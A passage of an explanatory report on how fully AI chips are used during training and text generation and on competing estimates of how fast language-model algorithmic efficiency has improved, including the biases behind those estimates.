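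Even 9.4% overstates how much of the chip's capacity does useful work, because the counter measures all activity. The H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of at least 64 rows, and with eight conversations only eight of those rows hold real data. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that the counter overstates useful arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 64. They add that filling the empty rows requires processing more tokens together, and that cleverer code could not reclaim them as spare capacity. With 32 conversations, the counter showed 72% activity for one of their models, even though half of every block was empty and memory delays still dominated. A "GPU utilisation" figure on a data centre's dashboard may overstate useful work in the same way.

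### What published training runs achieve

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance, 2024) | 12,288 GPUs | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 8,192 H100 | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta, 2024) | 16,384 H100 | 41% |
| Neurograf v1, medium sizes (2026) | 4 H100 | about 50% |
| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | 6,144 GB300 | 21% at steady speed |

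The PaLM figure comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%. The MegaScale figure comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and the developers reported the other figures themselves. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models small enough to train on four chips. Even at that scale, MFU was about 50% at best, and lower for the smallest and largest models.

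A mixture of experts like Beam is harder to run efficiently than a dense model, so Beam's low figure does not mean that engineering has got worse since 2022. A dense model of Beam's total size would take 21 times as many operations per token, so Reflection could accept half the utilisation of Llama 3 and still need far less chip time per token than that dense model would. Utilisation fell further when Reflection trained Beam on long texts. Median MFU was 13.7% with sequences of about 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000 tokens.

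The percentage of capacity used also depends on which peak it is measured against. Nvidia's engineers reached 368 trillion operations a second per H100 with DeepSeek-V3. That is 37% of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers, but they did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, for which the peak is twice as high, and the result is only 19% of that peak. The figure also comes from a benchmark in which they forced the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts, whereas tokens are spread less evenly in a real run.

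### What better code has gained

Inefficient code can leave almost all of a chip's capacity unused. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues (2020) multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A simple Python program took about seven hours. They rewrote it in C, a faster language, divided the work among 18 processor cores, kept data in fast memory close to each core, and used processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version took 0.41 seconds on the same machine, more than 60,000 times faster, but still reached only about 40% of the machine's peak speed.

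The standard libraries for training large models already contain fast matrix routines, so AI developers start near the end of that sequence rather than with the Python version, and their gains are much smaller.

The best-known example is FlashAttention, a "fused" kernel, meaning it combines several steps into one routine. Attention compares each token in a text with the others, producing a very large table of scores. Ordinary code writes this table to the chip's main memory and reads it back for the next step. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to stay in the fast memory on the chip, so it never writes the full table to main memory. The result is the same apart from rounding. *FlashAttention* (2022) reported training a small GPT-2 model in 2.7 days on eight chips, compared with 9.5 days using the popular Hugging Face code. Training was up to 1.7 times as fast as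 with Megatron-LM, which Nvidia's engineers had already optimised. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) made whole training runs up to 1.3 times as fast as with the original FlashAttention and reached 72% MFU on small models.

This kernel now seems to have little room left for improvement. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) improves on the fourth version by about 13% in one direction of the calculation, reaching 1,787 trillion operations a second, or nearly 80% of the chip's peak. The overall gain was 3.1% for causal attention, the kind used in models that write text, where each token draws only on earlier ones.

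Chips work faster with lower-precision numbers. An 8-bit number takes half as long to fetch as a 16-bit one, and recent chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second. In practice, training speed falls well short of doubling. Nvidia's engineers raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 chips by 22%, from 857 to 1,048 trillion operations a second, when they switched to 8 bits. The gain was limited because communication and the smaller steps did not speed up in proportion. In text generation, where fetching weights takes most of the time, halving their size can nearly double the speed. Lower precision also reduces accuracy, and developers have to keep that loss small.

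Batching, or processing many requests together, makes the largest difference to generation, because each reading of the weights serves the whole batch. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares a serving system that does this with simple code that handles requests one at a time. On a single H100, one audio model went from 53 to 5,695 tokens a second, a 108-fold gain, and its MFU rose from 0.1% to 10%. As with the Python program, the gain was so large because the original code was so inefficient. Batching is limited because users wait longer for each token when a chip serves many of them, and the chip has to store and read each conversation's record separately.

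With speculative decoding, a chip can generate several tokens for a single conversation each time it reads the model's weights. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in one pass, as if it were reading a prompt. It keeps the guesses that come before the first wrong one. Some of the arithmetic is wasted, but the arithmetic units would have been idle anyway. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2023) reports that the method ran a model with 11 billion parameters two to three times faster, with identical outputs. The gain should shrink when batches are large, because less of the chip's arithmetic capacity is then idle. Reflection built a guessing model with 1.9 billion parameters to accompany Beam.

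In training, engineers can also divide the work among chips better. *AsyncHZP* (2025) reports that a better division raised MFU for a 9-billion-parameter model from 33.8% to 40.4%. *InfraRSI* (2026), which automates such tuning, reports raising average MFU across four training workloads from 17.4% to 30.0%. Reliability work can bring comparable gains. Reflection relaunched Beam's training with a set of fixes for the last fifth of its steps, and the share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

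### Running to stay in place

Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a system at 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AI risk, makes this point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and adds that a number cannot be stored in less than one bit. He guesses that optimisation could yield a factor of 20 on slapdash code, and perhaps 3 on code that has already had many months of work.

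He also argues that much of this labour only keeps utilisation where it was, and the history of FlashAttention supports him. The second version made excellent use of Nvidia's A100. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it reached only 35% of the peak on the next chip, the H100, and that the third version was up to twice as fast and brought the figure back to 75%. Nvidia then released its Blackwell chips without the instructions that the third version depended on. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, found that it did not run there, and engineers had to write a fourth version. After these rewrites, the best attention kernels use roughly the same share of the chip as they did in 2023.

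Larger clusters have the same effect. Salpekar and colleagues changed Meta's system so that a failure stops only the group of chips where it happens. This cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time on about 100,000 chips from 44% to 80%, a 1.8-fold gain from software. The 32,000-chip cluster had reached at least 95% without this change, so the new software recovered most of a loss that the larger cluster had caused.

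This makes it easy to count the same progress twice. In an example from Byrnes, a company trains at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of problems with the connections, and then works back up to 60%. The company could describe the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. If it had doubled its chips, someone who multiplied the twofold growth in hardware by the 1.5-fold progress in software would conclude that effective compute had tripled, when it had only doubled. Byrnes suspects that some of the high estimates of yearly progress from AI companies contain this error, though he stresses that he has no experience of training language models.

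Evidence from small models also suggests that little is left to gain from using more of a chip's capacity. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, analysed a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Training time fell greatly between 2024 and 2026, almost entirely because contestants found ways to do fewer operations. Everything else, including better utilisation and lower precision, sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1. The contest began with well-optimised code, so Gundlach also compared the original training of GPT-2 in 2019 with a 2024 replication. After allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, he attributes a factor of a little over two to utilisation and similar gains. The inputs are uncertain enough that the true factor could be close to one, meaning almost no gain, or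 considerably larger than his estimate.

According to Gundlach, companies still invest so much in this work because it makes larger models possible. A small model on eight chips doesn't face hundreds of interruptions or traffic between buildings, so his contest is weak evidence of how much capacity large clusters waste. Judging by the Beam figures, they can waste a lot.

### The size of this overhang

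A well-run dense model at around 40% MFU can't reach the theoretical 2.5-fold gain, because some time always goes to memory and communication. Matching MegaScale's 55% would give a 1.4-fold gain. Sparse models have more room to improve. If Reflection could raise Beam's MFU to 30%, the average that *InfraRSI* reports after tuning, and keep useful time at 92% throughout, the same cluster would do twice as much training. The theoretical limit for Beam is a gain of less than eightfold.

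Text generation leaves more of a chip's capacity unused than training does, especially for an AI company that wants to run automated researchers and can put hundreds of them in one batch. Limited memory would keep the company from using all of that spare capacity. If the cluster in the earlier example generated text at a tenth of its training speed, it would need to run ten times as many copies to match that speed, but on long research tasks it would run out of memory at about four times as many. Running more would require reducing the memory each copy needs.

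These gains are useful, and AI systems that write good kernels might achieve them quickly. With hardware frozen, engineers would also no longer need to adapt code to new chips and larger clusters, so more of their work would raise utilisation instead of preserving it. But each gain can be made only once, so idle capacity can support a brief jump. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a factor of 2.5 equals about seven months of progress, and Beam's full theoretical reserve equals about 15 months.

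## How fast algorithmic efficiency has improved

Even a fully used chip can achieve more if the software needs fewer calculations to reach the same result. These savings have no obvious ceiling, and researchers have been measuring them for more than a decade. For training language models, published rates of efficiency improvement range from about 1.6-fold to about 60-fold a year. The rates differ partly because researchers disagree and partly because they use the same name for different measures.

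### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express a software improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra compute the old software would have needed to match the new, because raw scores are harder to compare. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much harder than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points, and translation and image recognition are scored on different scales.

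A compute-equivalent gain applies only to a particular task and level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that switching from older architectures to the transformer improved text prediction as much as using 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. For translation, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 system.

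Some studies give a yearly factor and others give the time in which the required compute falls by half. If it halves every *T* months, then

$$\text{yearly factor} = 2^{12/T}$$

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 16 months, efficiency improves 1.7-fold a year. If it halves every eight months, efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year. When progress is fast, a small difference in halving time makes a large difference to the yearly gain. A halving time of three months gives a 16-fold gain a year, and two months gives 64-fold.

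### Three ways of measuring the rate

Anson Ho, who has led several of these studies and wrote Epoch AI's newsletter essay on software progress, calls the simplest method "lines on a graph". The researcher picks a level of performance and plots the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of the line through these points is the rate of progress. This method requires little theory, but few models qualify at any one level, and different levels can give very different slopes.

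Researchers can avoid choosing a single performance level by using a statistical fit. They write an equation that relates performance to compute and release date, then find the parameter values that best match a large collection of models, which in effect averages over many levels. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, warns that this approach needs a lot of good data, which is seldom available, and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

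Both of these methods rely on models that companies happened to build. In a controlled experiment, researchers instead train old and new designs themselves and count the operations each one needs, so they can be fairly sure that the software caused the difference. Nobody will pay to train a 2014 design with a 2026 budget, so these experiments use small models. They also cover only the improvements the researchers thought to test.

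### Before language models

In 2013 Katja Grace surveyed six fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. According to Hernandez and Brown, she found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Grace advised treating this estimate as optimistic, because fields with fast progress and clear measures attract more attention.

Ho and colleagues describe a later test of programs for logic puzzles, in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran software from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and software from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so software and hardware improvements had contributed about equally over those twenty years.

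The pace can change a great deal within one field. Programs for mixed-integer optimisation, which companies use for scheduling and planning, doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, according to figures that Hernandez and Brown took from Robert Bixby. They note that Bixby ran a company that sells such programs. Koch and colleagues compared programs from around 2001 with those of 2020 and found only a 50-fold improvement, or a doubling about every three years.

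Hernandez and Brown made the first well-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency in neural networks. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet makes five guesses for each photograph in a standard test, and one of the five is right for 79.1% of the photographs. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later designs until each did as well. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and each pass took half as many operations. The required compute had halved every 16 months.

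The result of even this careful experiment depended on small decisions. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the data, although it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the training algorithm reduced the size of its adjustments, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs two- to fourfold without meaningfully affecting their final accuracy.

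In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later applied a statistical fit to image classification. They estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months from the experiment.

### Language models up to 2023

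Ho and colleagues extended this method to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text, and had enough information to use 231 of them. Performance here means prediction error, how badly a model guesses the next token. In a simplified form, the equation is

$$L = \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

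where *L* is the error, *P* the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *Y* the date of publication and *Y*<sub>0</sub> a reference year. The exponents α and β describe how much a larger model or more data lowers the error, while *a* and *b* describe how much it falls with the calendar alone. Ho and colleagues attribute the second effect to software.

Software makes a model of fixed size behave like a larger one at the rate *a*/α, and makes a fixed amount of data behave like a larger amount at the rate *b*/β. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two rates. If software doubled the effective size of models every 24 months and the effective quantity of data every 12, it would double effective compute every eight months.

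The result was close to that. The compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so efficiency improved 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The conference version of the study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gives a wider 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. People who say that software progress is "three times a year" are usually citing this work without its interval.

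Ho and colleagues extrapolated that software progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They call the extrapolation naive, and they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Nobody in 2014 trained a language model with anything close to the compute used in 2023, so no model from that year can be used to check the figure.

They also tested whether progress had sped up or slowed down. Splitting the data at 2017 suggested faster progress afterwards, but splits at other years showed little difference. The method can't separate better algorithms from better training text, so "algorithmic progress" in this study includes improvements in data quality.

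### Models since 2023

Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It treats each score as depending on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the scores can be used to estimate both quantities and put all the models on one scale, including pairs that never took the same test.

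They then assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *C* is ability, *F* is training compute in FLOP, *k* is how much ability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the software. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data, so compute should explain the differences between them. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and the yearly gain in efficiency was therefore

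$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

or about sixfold. Since *k* divides the exponent, modest errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the intervals for the three families together span 1 to 50. All of this depends on just 12 models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also analysed their data in other ways. When they estimated *k* from all models at once, the rate dropped to between 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold. That is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better software, so this method attributes some of the software's effect to compute. Fitting compute and release date together gave a twentyfold rate, but the two rise so closely together that their effects are hard to separate. Drawing lines on a graph gave results from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. These results vary so widely that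 any one of them alone could be very misleading about how precisely the data determine the rate.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the highest well-known estimate. Scher used models released between 2023 and 2025 and fitted a separate trend line for each score level on an index that averages many benchmarks. The median slope was a 16-fold efficiency gain per year. The mean slope, calculated on a logarithmic scale and weighted by how much he trusted each level, was about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold gain the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

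The median is the better summary, because a few odd models can produce absurd rates of progress. Epoch AI points out that one of Scher's score levels implied 30,000-fold progress a year. It also gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. More likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed to.

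In his February 2026 essay, Anson Ho reviewed this evidence and gave a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike his 2024 estimate, this covers all training, including post-training. He says his number might change from one day to the next and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", but he still thinks several-fold a year is likely because the results of quite different methods are all consistent with it. He also compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how scores rose with compute among OpenAI's earlier models, he estimates that software improved two- to fivefold a year.

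### With data and model size held fixed

Controlled comparisons of language models give lower rates. The public contest described earlier, in which programmers race to train a small model to a fixed accuracy, keeps the training text and model size constant. Gundlach calculates that the operations needed fell about 30-fold in total, or 1.6-fold a year.

That yearly figure depends on the start date chosen. The contest began in 2024, but its baseline was a GPT-2-style model and contestants could use everything people had learned since 2019, so Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years. Over the roughly two years of the contest itself, the same gain would be more than fivefold a year. Some of the winning tricks also work only for small models, and some probably suit the contest better than they suit real training.

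Better use of data adds substantially to the gain. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the smallest GPT-2 model on one test with about a tenth of the tokens that OpenAI had apparently used. Including that factor of ten, Gundlach estimates a total gain of about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The estimate is rough because OpenAI published little about GPT-2's training and because part of the saving came from no longer training the model on the same text many times.

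Gundlach and his colleagues had earlier retrained old and new designs at several sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). For models of around 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, he gets a 155-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or just under 1.6-fold a year. He finds the match with the contest suspiciously close, and it doesn't hold over the years that both cover. From 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a 2.9-fold gain and the contest implies 6.8-fold. The experiments also imply higher rates for larger models, about 2.2-fold a year when extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

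### The cost of running models

Efficiency in running models improves at a separate rate, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 from the prices companies charge. Among leading models, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. To remove these effects, they looked only at open models, which many companies compete to offer, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year.

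The price of a fixed level of performance can fall much faster. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) cites a more than 280-fold drop over two years in the cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on MMLU, or about 17-fold a year. Lu warns against comparing this figure directly with estimates for training. Training a small model on far more text than usual, for example, makes it cheaper to run at a given level of performance but more expensive to train.

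### Why the estimates disagree

The main estimates are easier to compare as yearly factors:

| Estimate | What it measures | Method | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute for AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | Retraining | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI (vision) | Training compute for image classification | Statistical fit | 2.5 (95% interval 1.4–8) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for predicting text, 2012–2023 | Statistical fit | 2.7 (95% interval 1.8–6.3) |
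| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training compute for language models of about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, 2012–2023 | Retraining | 1.6 |
| Gundlach (contest) | Training compute for a small language model with fixed data and size, 2019–2026 | Contest records | 1.6, or 2.2 with better data |
| Ho and colleagues (Rosetta Stone) | Training compute for a given ability across benchmarks, models since 2023 | Statistical fit | 6 (range 1–50) |
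| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with an existing model, 2023–2025 | Lines on a graph | 16 to 60 |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | Judgement | 10 (80% interval 2–50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (inference) | Cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | Market prices | about 3 |

Scher's estimate is high partly because catching up is easier than leading. A company that wants to match an existing model knows that the goal is reachable, can often find out roughly how others reached it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The leader may also have used more compute than it needed. It is harder to measure how much further a leading company's own compute would go with better software, because this requires a guess at how well the old software would have done with much more compute. But that gain is the one that matters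 for self-improving AI, since an AI system at the frontier has no better model to copy.

Post-training can make estimates of algorithmic progress too low or too high. Studies that measure only pre-training miss later gains, such as those from reasoning models, which raised scores on some mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. Studies of recent models include the better scores but often leave out the post-training compute behind them, so they overstate the software's efficiency. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which training estimates don't count. According to Epoch AI, companies publish too little about their post-training compute to establish a trend.

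Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores more than general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with those they don't. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two to three months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference may be due to chance. A test this rough could easily miss moderate tuning, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain efficiency gains of several-fold a year.

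### Hidden differences between laboratories

A more serious criticism is that Ho and colleagues' statistical fits assume software quality depends only on the date, so that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. This is untrue. If the differences between developers were random, they would only make the estimate less precise. But *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that they can also bias it, because developers decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work.

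His argument is easiest to follow with data alone. Taking logarithms of the data part of the earlier equation, and adding the hidden differences, gives

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - b(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

where ε is how far a developer's software is above or below the trend for that year. The rate of progress is *b*/β. Nobody can observe ε, so the fit leaves it out.

If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the benefit of their methods to data, which makes β too large and the estimated rate of progress too low. The errors reverse if companies with better methods decide they can beat their rivals with less data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the sizes of these errors depend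 on how much he assumed developers differ.

To assess the real direction of the bias, Whitfill compares the fitted β of about 0.04 with the value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments. If hidden quality explained the whole gap, Ho and colleagues would have overstated the rate by a factor of about nine. Applying that correction to the whole growth rate would reduce it from 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year.

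Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons not to accept the full correction. The experiments measure how quickly error shrinks towards a minimum that no amount of data can remove. Ho and colleagues left this minimum out of their main equation, so their β describes the whole error, which shrinks more slowly than the part above the minimum. Leaving it out should reduce *b* as well as β, so the ratio between them may be nearly right. Ho and colleagues report that including it made no practical difference to their halving times. Growth of 12% a year is also far below what researchers have found by retraining models, a method unaffected by hidden differences between companies. In a later fit, Whitfill and two colleagues estimated threefold growth a year, with an interval from 2 to 40.

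The criticism still means the interval from a statistical fit is too narrow, because it covers random error but not this kind of bias. More data of the same sort wouldn't remove the bias. Whitfill recommends using experiments, or cases in which something unrelated to a company's methods changed how much compute it had.

### Software compared with hardware

How software gains compare with hardware gains depends on whether "hardware" means cheaper chips or all the growth in compute. Software gains have been larger than those from cheaper chips. The compute needed for AlexNet-level vision fell 44-fold, while Moore's law at its original pace would have given an 11-fold gain. For language models from 2014 to 2023, a doubling every two years would have given a gain of about 23-fold, compared with a naive estimate of 22,000-fold for software. Even if the true software gain was a hundred times smaller,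 it was still much larger than the hardware gain.

When data is held fixed, the gains from software and hardware are closer. Gundlach estimates that the price of a calculation at peak speed fell 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, or 1.6-fold a year, the same as his rate for software. His hardware figure is probably too high, because the speed he uses for Nvidia's H100 is about twice its normal peak for 16-bit numbers. With the lower speed, the hardware gain is about 5.5-fold, or 1.4-fold a year. For very small models, hardware may have improved more than software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a software gain of only about 20-fold at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP over the whole period, which is less than the hardware gain.

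Software looks much less dominant when compared with the growth in total training compute, which also reflects rising budgets. Training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in text prediction to larger models and more data, and the rest to software. More recently, frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year. Central estimates of software progress are both above and below that rate, so it is unclear which has grown faster.

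Better software has probably improved training at least as much as cheaper chips have, except perhaps for very small models. A reasonable estimate is that software efficiency has improved several-fold a year, including gains from better data and post-training. The evidence does not support a more exact figure, and rates of 20-fold or more are appropriate only for companies that are catching up.

The remaining uncertainty matters a great deal if hardware stops growing. If software efficiency has grown 1.6-fold a year, it would have to double 4.4 times as often to make up for the lost fivefold annual growth in compute. If it has grown tenfold a year, it would have to double only 1.7 times as often. Both calculations assume that software would have improved just as quickly without the growth in compute, which is doubtful if some of the largest gains appear only in large models.

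## Where the gains came from, and whether they needed more hardware

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, are almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because both models are transformers and their designs look fairly similar. One explanation is that a few old inventions became more valuable as developers trained larger models. Another is that the training text improved far more than the algorithms. A laboratory with fixed hardware could still improve its text, but its old inventions would stop growing in value.

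### Small improvements to the design

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace where the gains came from. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components one at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same prediction error.

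| Change from older to newer component | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the network's units | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

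These gains do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern components together, they measured a 1.33-fold difference, not the 3.55-fold difference predicted from the separate results. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers suggest that the parts of a design suit one another. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

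Even the small numbers are uncertain. Comparing individual training runs, instead of lines fitted through many runs, changed the 1.33 to 2.7 and the 7.9 to 5.9. For three improvements that are hard to test in small models, rough estimates were taken from other studies: twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. All of this together comes to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for 2012 to 2023.

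### Designs that improve at different rates

The missing gains could come from improvements that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters. An LSTM stores information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

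No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum error of 1.9. The rest of the error closely followed a power law in training compute *C*:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so ten times as much compute cut the remaining error by 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the lines to the training budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77-fold.

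The later components did not have this effect. A transformer with its four post-2017 components replaced had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. The choice between SGD and AdamW also made little difference to the slope.

### How progress can appear without a new algorithm

A simplified example shows what different slopes do to a measured rate. Suppose an old design and a new one perform equally well at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP. With more compute, the old design's remaining error falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.06</sup> and the new design's in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.08</sup>. To match a new model trained with compute *C*, the old design needs an amount *C*<sub>old</sub> that satisfies

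$$\left(\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{10^{15}}\right)^{-0.06} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{-0.08}$$

Solving for the compute-equivalent gain yields

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{15}}\right)^{1/3}$$

so the gain rises tenfold whenever compute rises a thousandfold.

| Compute used by the new design | Compute the old design would need | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 1 |
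| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 10 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 100 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,000 |

A developer could adopt the new design once, never change the software again, and increase training compute fivefold a year. Its efficiency gain over the old design would then grow by 71% a year, even though its software would be no better than when it trained its first model with the new design. The gain would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

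Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example using their own figures. If developers trained ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts, efficiency would seem to grow about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stay at twice that of ordinary transformers. So a fast rate of improvement over an old baseline does not guarantee any improvement over current models.

### The proportions of size and data

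A developer with more compute can use it to train a larger model or to train on more text. Under the Kaplan rule, from a 2020 OpenAI study, most of the extra compute goes to a larger model. Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, model size and training text grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer following the Kaplan rule would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use about 1.9 times as much text, while one following the Chinchilla rule would multiply both by about 3.2.

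Later work traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models used to derive it. Following the rule wasted little compute at that size, but more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Chinchilla's equations are correct and derived how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and 18 at 10<sup>24</sup>. They caution that nobody knows which rule many of the developers followed, so the correction may have saved less compute than this.

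### The extrapolated total

To compare their findings with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and all the improvements that do not depend on scale for 2.6-fold. Together these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

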